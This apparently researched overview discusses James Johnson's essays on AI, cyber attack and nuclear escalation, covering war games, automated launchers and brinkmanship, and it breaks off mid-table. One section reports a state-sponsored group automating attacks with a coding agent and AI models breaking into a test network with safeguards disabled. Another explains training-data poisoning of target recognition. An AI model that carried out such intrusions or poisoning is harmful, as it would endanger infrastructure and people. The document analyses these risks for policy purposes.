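# James Johnson's War on the Rocks essays on AI, cyber attack and nuclear brinkmanship

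## Who is James Johnson, and what did he write for War on the Rocks?

James Johnson is a scholar of strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen. He studies how artificial intelligence could affect nuclear deterrence (the use of nuclear threats to discourage an attack) and help turn a crisis between nuclear-armed states into a nuclear war. Most of this work is in books and academic journals, but between 2020 and 2023 he also published three short essays on the subject in War on the Rocks, a US website on defence and foreign policy. He wrote the first with Eleanor Krabill and the other two alone.

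Johnson worked in finance for 20 years before he entered academia, according to *OE in high places*, a notice from his former school, Queen Elizabeth's School, Barnet. When the first essay came out, in January 2020, he was a postdoctoral research fellow at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, part of the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in Monterey, California. Krabill was then a master's student in nonproliferation and terrorism at the same institute. By October 2021 Johnson had moved to the University of Aberdeen, where he wrote the other two essays as a lecturer and is now senior lecturer and director of strategic studies. He also advises the US Department of Defense, the UK Ministry of Defence and NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, according to his university profile.

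Johnson's first book on AI, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare* (2021), is about the United States, China and the stability of deterrence between them. *AI and the Bomb* (2023) is the closest to the essays. According to the University of Aberdeen's announcement, *Dr James Johnson publishes new book AI and the Bomb*, it examines whether AI will make accidental nuclear war more likely and, if so, how to reduce the risk. The reviewer in Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023) called it "the most important book about preventing nuclear war" of recent years. Johnson's next book, *The AI Commander* (2024), is about command and ethics in teams of humans and machines.

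Johnson is writing another book, *Machines at the Brink*, during a visiting post at Harvard. His Belfer Center profile, *James Johnson*, gives the book's subject as AI-enabled decision-support systems in international crises. These systems analyse intelligence, forecast what an adversary will do and suggest responses, while a human still decides. Two of his articles cover related subjects. *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink* (2026) concerns generative AI in nuclear crises. In *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making* (2026), Johnson argues that a leader's style of thinking matters as much as the workings of the AI, because a flexible leader and a doctrine-bound one will treat the same machine advice very differently.

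### War on the Rocks and its readers

War on the Rocks went online in July 2013. In *Introducing War on the Rocks* (2013), its founder, Ryan Evans, promised analysis "through a realist lens", by which he meant seeing international affairs as a struggle among states for power. He wanted experienced writers, both scholars of war and people who had served or worked in war zones.

War on the Rocks has a broad readership that leans towards people with a professional stake. Its *Editorial Guidelines for Pitching and Submitting* describes readers who range from ordinary soldiers to admirals and from graduate students to cabinet secretaries. The editors currently want unsolicited pieces of 800 to 2,500 words, with the thesis in the first or second paragraph and no jargon. Johnson's essays put the thesis near the top, but they use some jargon, and a newcomer needs several definitions to follow the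 arguments.

The essays reached some of their intended readers. In October 2023 Johnson spoke to Strategic Multilayer Assessment, a programme of the US military's Joint Staff. The notice for the session, NSI's *AI and the Bomb* (2023), lists the 2022 and 2023 essays as recommended reading.

### The three essays

The first essay, *AI, Cyberspace, and Nuclear Weapons*, appeared on 31 January 2020. In it, Johnson and Krabill (2020) asked how the links between AI and cyberspace might affect the security of nuclear systems. They argued that a new generation of AI-assisted cyber attack tools will probably raise the risk of military escalation, especially unintended escalation.

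In *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War*, published on 29 July 2022, Johnson asks the broader question of whether technologies like AI will increase the risk of nuclear war. He argues that AI will probably reinforce the destabilising effects of other advanced weapons, and so raise tension between nuclear powers, without transforming strategy on its own. He describes how militaries could use AI, from early warning to missile guidance, and then tells a fictional story of a "flash war" over Taiwan.

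The third essay, *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, appeared on 28 September 2023, during Russia's war in Ukraine. Johnson asks how AI-enabled warfare might affect human psychology in a nuclear crisis. He discusses brinkmanship, the practice of pressing an opponent by raising the shared risk of disaster, and the strategist Thomas Schelling's theory of it. He argues that once AI is part of warfare, the dangers of brinkmanship outweigh any bargaining advantage a state could hope to gain.

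Over the three essays, Johnson's focus shifts from machines that an attacker can fool to leaders who misjudge one another. A later essay for the site, *Is there a Human in the Machine?* (2024), is about soldiers who treat military AI as if it were human, not nuclear war.

### Nuclear command, second strikes and dual-use systems

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the people, sensors, networks and procedures a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. It includes, for example, the radar that picks up what looks like an incoming missile, the link that carries the radar's data to a command post, the officers who judge whether the signal is genuine, the leader who decides how to respond, and the codes that let a submarine crew tell a real launch order from a false one.

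NC3 has to meet two competing demands. The weapons must always be ready when the proper authority orders their use, and nobody must ever be able to fire them by accident or without that authority. In the 2023 essay, Johnson uses the standard terms positive control, for the features that let a valid order through, and negative control, for those that prevent any other use. A lock that opens only with a code from the capital strengthens negative control but weakens positive control, because the weapons can't be used if an attack destroys the capital.

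Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Submarines are the usual example, because their missiles, hidden at sea, would remain even if a surprise attack destroyed every missile silo and bomber base. A state has little reason to strike first if it expects retaliation, or to panic if it can retaliate itself.

A government that doubts its second strike comes under pressure to fire its nuclear weapons before an enemy destroys them or cuts the links that control them ("use them or lose them"). In the 1980s, the political scientist Barry Posen described how this could happen in a conventional war in Europe, as RAND Corporation researchers recount in *Dangerous Thresholds*, their 2008 study of escalation for the US Air Force. NATO forces would have attacked Soviet air-defence radars and hunted Soviet missile submarines in the Arctic.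 Moscow could then have found its early warning crippled and its surviving nuclear force shrinking, and nervous leaders might have used nuclear weapons while they still had them, even if no NATO commander intended a nuclear first strike. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, similarly argues that whether newer weapons could disarm an opponent matters less than whether the opponent thinks they could.

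The danger grows when a system is dual-use, meaning that it serves both nuclear and conventional forces. James Acton (2018), in *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and Control Capabilities*, gives the example of US early-warning satellites, which detect incoming nuclear attacks and also help missile defences intercept conventional missiles. Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, imagines a war in Europe in which US defences keep shooting down Russia's conventional missiles. Russia attacks the US warning system to get its missiles through. The US government may then conclude that a nuclear attack is coming, because it has lost part of its ability to detect one.

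Johnson also applies "dual-use" to commercial AI with military applications, which is the more common meaning in technology policy. He calls a missile that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead "dual-capable", and his example is China's DF-ZF, a hypersonic glide vehicle. A defender who sees such a missile approaching cannot tell which warhead it carries.

### Three ways to escalate without meaning to

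Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as crossing a significant line. A state may escalate on purpose, to avoid defeat or to send a message. Johnson's essays are mostly about escalation that states do not intend, which he sorts into inadvertent, accidental and catalytic escalation.

Inadvertent escalation starts when one side deliberately does something it considers tolerable, and the other side sees it as far more threatening and responds accordingly. The RAND researchers' main historical case is Korea in 1950. US-led United Nations forces drove back the North Korean invasion and then pushed north. Officials had considered whether China might intervene and dismissed the idea. Beijing had tried to signal that it would, but too subtly, and did not realise that Washington had missed the message. China entered the war, which went on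 for two more years. Historians long thought the trigger was the UN approach to the Yalu River, on the Chinese border. Later work in Chinese records suggests that the line Beijing cared about was the 38th parallel, much further south, which shows that an adversary's threshold can be hard to identify even with hindsight.

Accidental escalation begins with an event nobody intended, such as a malfunction, a false alarm, a navigation error or an unauthorised launch. For example, on 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force bombed Berlin the following night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz, the bombing campaign against British cities.

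In catalytic escalation, a third party sets two states against each other. The idea dates from the Cold War, when strategists worried that a small nuclear power might deliberately start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. The name comes from chemistry, where a catalyst sets off a reaction without being changed itself. No catalytic nuclear war has ever happened. Johnson's modern example, in the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, is a false 2016 news story that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too. Israel's defence ministry then exposed the story as fiction. The episode was minor, and a tweet is far from a launch order, but the minister had publicly responded to a threat that no state had made.

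Real events can fit more than one of these descriptions. In the 2021 article, Johnson describes a third party that interferes with a state's NC3 while posing as its rival. The victim mistakes the intrusion for the start of an attack and responds. This escalation is catalytic in origin, but the response rests on the kind of misreading that drives inadvertent escalation. The War on the Rocks essays first use the term "catalytic" in 2023, although Johnson and Krabill described similar third-party plots in 2020.

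Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation need different remedies. Threats can deter a government that is weighing whether to escalate. They do little about inadvertent escalation, because the government does not know it is about to cross a line. As the RAND researchers put it, such an adversary "does not need to be frightened but, instead, enlightened". Preventing accidents requires reliable equipment, training and discipline. The remedies can also interfere with each other, because forces on high alert may deter a deliberate attack but also make accidents more likely.

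"Unintentional" is a slightly misleading word for all this, since somebody usually makes a decision, as China's leaders did when they entered Korea. Truly inadvertent wars are rare, according to the MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents*, and few conflicts have begun without policymakers' authorisation. Johnson's argument only requires leaders to order a war based on a false understanding of what the other side is doing.

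### What the essays take for granted about AI

All three essays start from a fairly modest view of AI. Johnson and Krabill call it a "manifestation", not the cause, of trends already under way: war was getting faster, leaders had less time to decide, and nuclear and conventional forces were becoming harder to separate. Johnson is plainest in 2022, when he writes that AI "in isolation" is unlikely to be a strategic game changer, but will probably make war faster still and cut decision time further. The 2023 essay repeats the point about speed and decision time, and adds disinformation and a smaller role for human judgement.

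Older literature supports the claim that these trends came first. In 2008 the RAND researchers warned that technology that lets a force fight with more speed, range and lethality also lets it cross escalation thresholds faster. They added that "weapons do not escalate; rather, people escalate with weapons". Ten years later, Acton attributed the growing exposure of nuclear command systems to cyber weapons, precision munitions, digitisation and military doctrine, without citing AI as a cause.

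If AI mainly amplifies other things, its most dangerous uses may lie outside the launch system. In 2022 Johnson expected AI to have little direct effect on nuclear command and control. Militaries had automated parts of it for decades, and nuclear-armed states broadly agreed that they should not hand launch decisions to AI, though he called that consensus fragile. He focused on the risks from AI in the surrounding systems: the sensors that supply warnings, the cyber tools that could corrupt them, and the conventional weapons that could threaten nuclear forces.

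The weakest part of the premise is the claim that leaders will have less time. Johnson acknowledged in 2022 that AI could also slow a crisis down by giving commanders a clearer picture earlier, and so more time to think. He acknowledged this again in 2023, but expected the faster pace of war to use up the time gained. He does not measure either effect, so the claim rests on his judgement about which will be larger.

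## How could AI-assisted cyber attacks lead to nuclear war?

In the 2020 essay, Johnson and Krabill argue that AI will make cyber attacks faster, larger and harder to trace, and that a nuclear-armed state could misread such an attack and escalate. A government that merely suspects tampering with its nuclear command, control and communications systems can no longer be sure of its warnings or its ability to retaliate, even if the attacker has not taken over a missile or forged a launch order.

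### Three links between AI and cyber attack

Johnson and Krabill first argue that the more software and autonomy a physical machine has, the more ways a hacker can make it do harm. In their example from 2016, a hacker stopped a Jeep on a busy highway and then interfered with its steering. The head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, according to the agency's *Cyber chief* (2026).

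AI systems are also targets. An intruder who breaks into a military's intelligence-analysis system could steal its algorithms and large amounts of data and use them to guide precision strikes.

The third link, which matters most for the rest of the essay, is that AI makes existing kinds of cyber attack more powerful. Johnson and Krabill expected AI tools to let even a low-skilled attacker get through an adversary's defences. They suggested that cheap, automated tools, possibly from the black market, could threaten nuclear-powered submarines in port for maintenance. At sea, these submarines are "air-gapped", or cut off from outside networks.

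Johnson and Krabill grant that AI could help defenders too. A program can learn a network's normal traffic and flag anything unusual. It can search code for flaws before an attacker finds them, or match a fragment of malicious code to known malware, which may help identify the culprit. Faster analysis of sensor data could also give commanders earlier and more precise warnings, and so prevent some accidents. But they caution that each learning system in a defence gives the attacker one more thing to manipulate.

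### From a discovered intrusion to a nuclear crisis

Escalation can begin when a state finds an intruder in the networks that serve its nuclear forces. Early in a cyber operation, the victim usually cannot tell spying from preparation for an attack, because both start with someone getting in and looking around. The victim can wait if the intruder is only spying, but if the intruder is about to cut the links to its missiles, it could lose its deterrent by waiting. A government that assumes the worst may put its nuclear weapons on high alert, which alarms the other side. At the extreme, the government faces the same "use them or lose them" pressure that Posen described in a conventional war.

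Johnson and Krabill accepted that AI could not, in 2020, credibly threaten a state's second-strike capability, but they thought the mere perception of such a threat would be destabilising. They also made the bolder claim that even slight uncertainty about a rival's AI-assisted cyber tools would make both sides more willing to strike first.

Johnson and Krabill report that Chinese analysts regard an intrusion into China's NC3 as highly escalatory, even if the intruder only wants to spy. Russian analysts tend to see their own network as more isolated and therefore fairly safe, so the same American spying operation might cause more alarm in Beijing than in Moscow. But Russian confidence could also be dangerous, because a government that trusts its network may also trust a false warning that arrives over it. Chinese concerns have since widened to include AI itself. The Jamestown Foundation, a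 US research institute, describes Chinese experts who fear that AI will help an enemy find and destroy the forces China needs for retaliation, although they also see uses for AI in China's own NC3.

Lack of time makes misreading more likely. Operators at the North American Aerospace Defense Command, which watches for attacks on the United States and Canada, have less than three minutes to assess and confirm the first signs of an incoming attack. Johnson and Krabill, who take the figure from open sources, argue that nobody could detect a cyber attack on a nuclear system, verify it and trace it in the time available for a launch decision. Their argument is stronger for false missile alerts than for intrusions in general, because a technician who finds spyware in a command network in peacetime may have days or weeks to investigate.

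Johnson had already made much of this case in *The AI-cyber nexus*, an academic article that the Journal of Cyber Policy put online on 9 December 2019, less than two months before the essay appeared. Johnson (2019) argued that AI-enhanced cyber tools would raise the risk of inadvertent escalation because states were mixing nuclear with non-nuclear weapons and war was getting faster. The essay keeps that thesis and adds accidental escalation. It drops the article's emphasis on US-China relations, which Johnson had listed among the keywords, and covers nuclear rivals in general.

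The claims in the essay are also less certain than those in the article. Johnson concludes in the article's abstract that future AI-enhanced "counterforce" tools (tools for disabling an opponent's nuclear forces) will compromise nuclear assets. In the essay, he and Krabill concede that AI's impact on nuclear security "remains largely theoretical".

### The deepfake and the airliner

Johnson and Krabill illustrate the danger with two fictional examples. In the first, State A wants two rivals, B and C, to fight. It uses proxy hackers to release a deepfake, a fake video or recording made with AI, in which B's senior commanders plot a surprise strike on C. Someone leaks the deepfake into C's AI-assisted intelligence system. C believes it is real and escalates, and B retaliates.

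Johnson and Krabill introduce this story as "unintentional and unprovoked escalation", then call the escalation deliberate right after telling it. Each description fits some of the governments involved. A intends the conflict from the start. C escalates on purpose, but only because it believes a lie about B, and B responds on purpose to what C has actually done. Neither B nor C wanted a war. The story is therefore a clear case of what Johnson later called catalytic escalation. It fits inadvertent escalation poorly, because B did nothing for C to misread.

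The plot works only if C acts without checking. Before attacking a nuclear power, C's leaders would presumably look for other evidence, such as movement at B's missile bases, and find none. The false news story that provoked Pakistan's defence minister in 2016, which Johnson recounts for the Modern War Institute, shows that a fabrication can reach a senior official. But Israel could deny that story because it was public. In the fictional case, the fake travels through a secret channel, so B doesn't know about it and cannot deny it. This secrecy is the most convincing part of the example, and it would also prevent a denial if the fake were a forged document instead of a deepfake.

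In the second example, State A attacks the sensors and target-recognition software of one of State B's weapon systems, and the software mistakes a civilian object, such as an airliner, for a military target. Johnson and Krabill think the trick would be unlikely to fool the human eye, but the system acts before B's human supervisors can notice the deception and correct it, and B escalates. A again intends the deception, but B's escalation is accidental because nobody in B meant to attack a civilian aircraft.

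The airliner story stops well short of nuclear war. Johnson and Krabill do not say whose airliner it is or why an attack on it would involve nuclear forces. They partly fill this gap by saying that even if a military eventually discovers that someone deceived its early-warning system, the tension from the alert may already have led it to ready its nuclear weapons.

Johnson and Krabill use "data poisoning" loosely in this essay, for almost any attack that makes a weapon system malfunction. Strictly, poisoning corrupts the data from which a machine-learning system learns, while spoofing feeds false inputs to a system already in use. For example, an attacker could poison a target-recognition program by slipping mislabelled pictures into its training data, so that it learns to classify a certain airliner as a bomber. An attacker who sends a false radar signal to an unaltered program is spoofing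 it.

The airliner story is about spoofing. The deepfake is also closer to spoofing than to poisoning, because it is false evidence given to a working intelligence system. It would become poisoning only if C later trained the system on it.

Spoofing and poisoning call for different defences. A second, independent sensor may expose a spoofed signal. Poisoning can take place long before a crisis and stay hidden until then, and a second system offers little protection if it learned from the same data. Johnson and Krabill cite a workshop at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, on the risk that an attacker who corrupts the training phase could make a whole network of algorithms unreliable. In October 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) concluded from work with the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute that poisoning may also be easier than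 it looked in 2020.

### Fear and confidence in war games

Johnson and Krabill expect fear to drive escalation, because a state that doubts its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) will be tempted to strike first. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) tested that idea with a war game in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* and got a different result.

The game had 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirs up an uprising in a border region and takes the region over. In the second, the neighbour invades and is considering using nuclear weapons first.

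The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four groups. One group had an "exploit", a cyber weapon that would probably cut off the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear attacks. Another had a "vulnerability", meaning that, according to intelligence reports, the neighbour had the same weapon to use against them. A third group had both, and a control group had neither.

No team chose a nuclear attack in the first scenario. In the second, 21% of teams with only an exploit chose one, as did 11% of teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability. No team without an exploit used nuclear weapons. These numbers are small, since the overall rate of 9% is about ten teams at most.

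The teams with only a vulnerability never used nuclear weapons, although they should have been the most likely to do so if fear for the deterrent led to early use. In the second scenario, they were also the least likely to put nuclear forces on alert. About 60% of players in this group said the vulnerability made them more restrained in the first scenario, and 48% said so in the second. Some explained that they were not sure their own weapons would work.

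Teams with an exploit were bolder. In the second scenario, 82% of teams that had an exploit and no vulnerability used it, as did 92% of teams that had both. Many players considered a cyber attack covert and less likely to escalate the conflict than the alternatives. Forty-three teams wrote plans to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces. Of those plans, 39 relied on the cyber exploit, and 19 of the 39 combined it with other means, such as air strikes. More than 30% of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway.

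This is fairly strong evidence against the claim that uncertainty about cyber weapons makes both sides more willing to strike first. It fits better with a lesser warning in Johnson and Krabill's essay, that a successful intrusion could lead either side to misjudge its power to retaliate and so take more risks.

Vulnerability was also dangerous indirectly, because some teams responded to it by giving lower-level commanders the authority to launch or by planning to automate retaliation. One team told its commanders to answer a successful cyber attack on NC3 with nuclear weapons. Under such an order, a malfunction mistaken for an attack could start a nuclear war, much like the accidental escalation in the essay.

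The game did not test part of the essay's argument. It had no AI and no live opponent who could misread a team's moves. The vulnerable teams learned of their weakness from a briefing, whereas the government in Johnson and Krabill's account discovers an intruder by chance and has to guess the motive. Only 16% of the players had nuclear expertise. Schneider and colleagues also made the exploit far more powerful than a real one would probably be, to study the worst case.

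### AI attackers and defenders in 2026

Johnson and Krabill's forecast of cheap, automated attacks has largely come true for ordinary computer networks. ThreatBeat's *When AI Runs the Operations* recounts that in November 2025 Anthropic concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent against about thirty targets and automated 80% to 90% of the operation. A year later, the UK's NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The agency attributed the lower costs to widely available hacking software combined with cheap AI models, and said that none of the weaknesses under attack were new.

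In a result dated 1 December 2026, two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into a simulated company network called Zero Energy without human help in every run they completed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The network had strong security controls and no deliberate way in. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, puts GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost at $168 and the cost of its fastest run at about $50.

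An unskilled attacker cannot simply repeat this, because AISI had switched off the safeguards in the public versions. Models that anyone can download are a more likely source of trouble. In AISI's tests, two recent downloadable models performed about as well at cyber tasks as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, that gap had been six to ten months. AISI cautioned against using this result to predict whether downloadable models will match the latest jumps in capability.

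AI has helped defenders too. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, credits AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Developers of the widely used Linux operating system patched more than a thousand flaws in its core in one month. But Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that Horne's colleague Dave Chismon thinks attackers benefit more for now, because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely.

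However, Zero Energy is weak evidence about NC3. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The models still fail against harder targets. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a set of tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top "Elite" class.

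Nuclear networks are also designed differently from company networks. Schneider and colleagues think one exploit is unlikely to disable a state's NC3 unless the state has centralised it heavily and built in few backups. The political scientist Jon Lindsay goes further, writing in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* that the difficulty of gaining remote access to NC3 and covert control over it "cannot be overstated". Johnson and Krabill, by contrast, thought attacks on modern weapon systems would be "relatively easy to execute", citing Chinese researchers' remote hack of a Tesla. But Lindsay shares their concern that an attempted cyber attack on NC3 could cause confusion and miscalculation in a crisis.

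Nuclear networks may become more like ordinary ones. The United States is replacing analogue parts of its NC3 with digital ones, and the Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) expects this to make the system faster and more resilient but also to create new cyber vulnerabilities. The risk will depend heavily on how the networks are laid out. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* recommends fewer central hubs and more alternative routes, so that an attacker cannot count on success. A later article, *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, also links highly centralised networks to deliberate nuclear escalation, and complex, entangled ones to inadvertent escalation.

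Results like Zero Energy could affect a nuclear crisis even if no AI can break into NC3. A government that sees AI defeat one hard target after another may overrate what its own hackers could do to a rival's nuclear forces. Players in the war game showed this kind of overconfidence when they planned around a cyber weapon they did not have.

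## Does automating nuclear threats make them more convincing or only more dangerous?

Automating nuclear threats probably makes them both more convincing and more dangerous. Surveys of British adults and members of Parliament give some evidence that it makes them more convincing, but the case that it makes them more dangerous rests mostly on reasoning. In the 2023 essay, Johnson argues that the risks of brinkmanship in AI-enabled warfare rule out any likely gain in bargaining.

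### Schelling's answer to an unbelievable threat

A state that starts a nuclear war against another nuclear power can expect devastating retaliation, so its threat to start one is hard to believe. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who worked on nuclear strategy, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a leader who cannot credibly threaten to start a war can still do things that make one more likely. He called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". Whether war follows is partly outside the leader's control, and the opponent may give way to stop the risk from growing.

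*The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), by the political scientists Pauly and McDermott, retells Schelling's example of two climbers roped together at the edge of a cliff. Neither would push the other off, because both would die. But one can step closer to the edge, or dance on the loose gravel, until the other prefers to give in. In the usual reading of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy did something similar with his naval quarantine of Cuba. Shots at sea could have led to war, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was less willing to run that risk.

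A leader can also raise the danger without persuading anyone. In 1969 President Nixon wanted North Vietnam to believe he was angry enough to do anything, including use nuclear weapons. To support this, eighteen US bombers carrying thermonuclear weapons flew towards Soviet airspace and turned away at the last minute. A North Vietnamese official later explained that Nixon's threats had not worked because American troops were already leaving and his "stick" was getting smaller. But the operation did risk an accident, as untrained crews loaded the bombers at one base and two of the aircraft flew dangerously close to each other.

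### A game of chicken in numbers

Johnson compares crises in the digital age to a multiplayer game of chicken. In the basic game, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The numbers here are only an illustration, and are not Schelling's or Johnson's. Winning is worth +1, yielding −1 and disaster −100. If a leader who holds out meets disaster with probability r and wins otherwise, the expected value of holding out is:

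(1 − r) × 1 + r × (−100) = 1 − 101r

Holding out beats yielding only while this is greater than −1, which means while r is below 2/101, or about 2%.

The limit is higher for a leader with more to lose by yielding. If yielding means losing 5 instead of 1, holding out makes sense up to a risk of 6/101, or about 6%. A 4% risk should therefore make only the leader with less at stake give way, which is how Schelling's threat is supposed to produce a winner without a war.

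Suppose the leader with the 2% limit believes r is 1%. Holding out then seems worth −0.01, much better than the −1 for yielding. But false alarms and hacked sensors have raised the true risk to 4%, so holding out is actually worth −3.04, about three times as bad as yielding.

Johnson essentially argues that speed, disinformation and vulnerable networks expose both sides in a crisis to risks they did not choose and cannot measure. Delay increases the danger because small risks accumulate. For example, a 0.2% chance of disaster each day comes to about 2% over ten days.

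The extra risk need not be harmful if leaders know about it, because a leader who knew that r was 4% would yield. Johnson's conclusion therefore depends on leaders underestimating the risk, which is why so much of his essay is about psychology.

### For and against an automatic launcher

Letting a machine launch the weapons is the most extreme way to leave something to chance. Johnson discusses this through Schelling's "little black box", a device that would start a war automatically under preset conditions. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin supported the idea in War on the Rocks in 2019, arguing that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI because new weapons were shortening the time to react to an attack.

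Johnson sets out three advantages of automating nuclear threats. The machine's response depends on what the opponent does, so a state that announces the conditions for a launch leaves less room for misunderstanding. An opponent has little reason to test the threat in a war of nerves, because nobody can call the weapon back. And no leader has to find the resolve to carry out a threat that might go against their conscience or self-interest.

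The same features make the machine dangerous. Once it is running, nobody can stop it, even if the crisis has changed or the warning is false. An attacker could disable it with a cyber attack or drones. Someone could also use false signals to trick it into firing. Publishing the launch conditions would not remove either danger, and would show a third party what to fake.

Johnson's black box combines two different machines. One, described in a passage he quotes from Schelling, could start a war "on any given day" until the opponent gives in. It puts pressure on the opponent by creating a random risk of war. The other fires only when the opponent crosses a stated line, so it is more like a tripwire. If it worked perfectly, an opponent who stayed behind the line would be safe. Johnson's objections are strongest against a real tripwire, which would have faults and so would also create a random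 risk of war, though unintentionally.

Johnson also objects on moral grounds. Just war theory, the tradition of thought about when war is permissible, requires a proper authority to decide to fight. He argues that a launch without human intervention would fail this test. A defender of the machine could reply that the leader exercised proper authority by switching it on, though that leader would have approved a war without knowing how it would begin.

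Johnson cites Perimetr, a Soviet system known in the West as the Dead Hand, as a real example of such a machine. He calls it an automated system for launching nuclear retaliation and notes media reports that it now uses AI. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, describe it as only semi-autonomous. Once someone turned it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and then found no working link to the Soviet leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

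On this account, a person still made the final decision, so Perimetr was not a true Doomsday Machine. It also had a narrower purpose than Schelling's box, because it could be used only after a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. It could therefore support a threat to retaliate, but not a threat to use nuclear weapons first in a dispute over territory.

### Why leaders misjudge the risk

Johnson names two biases that lead people in power to underestimate accidents. One is the illusion of control, the tendency to overestimate how much they can steer events. The other is a tendency to see an adversary as more centralised and disciplined than it is. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's permission. A US president who assumed that the Kremlin controlled every battery would have taken this as a deliberate escalation.

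Both biases also appear in Pauly and McDermott's article, published some months before the essay, but the two works differ over where chance comes from. Schelling thought the uncertain element had to lie outside the threatener's control. Pauly and McDermott reply that accidents do not start nuclear wars by themselves, because a leader still has to choose how to respond. An opponent cannot be sure what a frightened, humiliated or furious person will choose, and that uncertainty gives the threat its force. They make an exception for a Doomsday Machine, which would remove the choice.

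If Pauly and McDermott are right, the argument for automation is somewhat weaker. A leader whose country has already suffered a nuclear attack gains nothing material by retaliating, so a rational opponent might doubt that the leader would do it. An automatic launcher would remove that doubt, but the human desire for revenge might too. Johnson makes the same point about revenge, though he does not use it to argue against the automatic launcher.

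Emotion is an unreliable tool, however. Fear tends to make people avoid risks, while anger makes them accept more risk and expect to win. A threat designed to frighten an opponent into yielding may instead enrage them into holding out. Pauly and McDermott suggest longer procedures for checking orders, more decisions that require two people, and hotlines between adversaries. All of these take time, and Johnson expects AI-enabled warfare to leave less of it.

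Johnson grants that AI could help tired leaders by sorting large amounts of information, and could even reduce some biases. But he doubts that it would make leaders consult more widely or consider more alternatives.

Experience will not easily correct these mistakes. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, notes that weather forecasters predict rain well over the next few days because they make many forecasts and soon learn whether they were right. Leaders have almost no comparable record for nuclear brinkmanship or untested military technology. She thinks the problem is worst under rulers who face few institutional limits and choose advisers for loyalty, since they may have nobody to tell them what a new system cannot do.

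Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, adds to the danger. Johnson suggests that people defer to algorithms because they seem scientific, work faster than humans can follow, or might turn out to be right when a person doubts them. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a computer error and did not pass it on. Schwartz and Horowitz relay the worry that the next person in his position might trust the machine.

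A computer program can also reinforce its users' prejudices by giving them back as what looks like independent evidence. The Soviet Union had a program called VRYAN, far simpler than modern AI, that assessed the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials gave it selective data that tended to confirm their view of the United States as aggressive. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, this bias contributed to the war scare of 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise called Able Archer.

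Johnson's last psychological point is that automated systems might miss signals of restraint. In a crisis, each side wants to show that it will fight if it has to and will hold back for now. A government might move missile launchers out of their bases, for example, while keeping its bombers on the ground. An analyst with a day to think could notice both. An automated system built to detect launch preparations might report only the launchers, and a commander with five minutes might look no further. This is plausible, but Johnson has no data on how often it would happen, and he describes his arguments as mostly deductive.

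### What happens when people face an automated threat

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a threat more persuasive. They asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces, but does not mention nuclear weapons. After giving their views, respondents read that he explicitly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses either. Humans keep control of the launch in the non-automated version of this threat, while in the automated version an AI system launches when Russian sensors detect a NATO attack.

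The researchers ran three studies, two with members of the public and one with MPs. Each member of the public read one of the explicit threats, while the MPs read both in random order. The table shows how responses to the automated threat differed from responses to the non-automated one.

| | 800 adults, September 2023 | About 1,060 adults, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
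| Perceived chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line | About 12 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
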